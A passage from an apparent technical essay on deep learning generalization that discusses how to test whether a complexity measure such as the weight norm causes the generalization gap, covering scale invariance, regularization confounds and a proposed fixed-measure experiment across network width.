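| Changing the measure at fixed width, on the same data, changes the gap as predicted | The measure, or something closely tied to it, affects generalization | Side effects of the intervention |

How one changes the measure matters a great deal, because some changes cannot affect test error. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which predicts the same classes if all its weights double. Its norm doubles and a bound based on that norm gets worse, but its test error stays the same. Zhang and Louis prove a similar result for networks whose normalization layers make them insensitive to the scale of their weights. A suitable schedule of rising learning rates can make the weights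 enormously larger while the network computes the same function at every step. In both cases, the size of the weights cannot itself cause test error.

Adding the measure to the training loss changes the learned function, but Jiang and colleagues point out two problems with interpreting the result. The penalty may make training harder for unrelated reasons. SGD may also already keep the measure low, in which case the penalty would have no effect even if the measure mattered for generalization.

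To test whether a measure accounts for the peak, an experimenter could use a penalty to hold the measure at the same value for every width, while still training the wider networks to zero error. If width affects the gap through the measure, most of the difference in the gap between networks at the threshold and much wider ones should disappear. If the difference remains, the measure cannot be the whole explanation.
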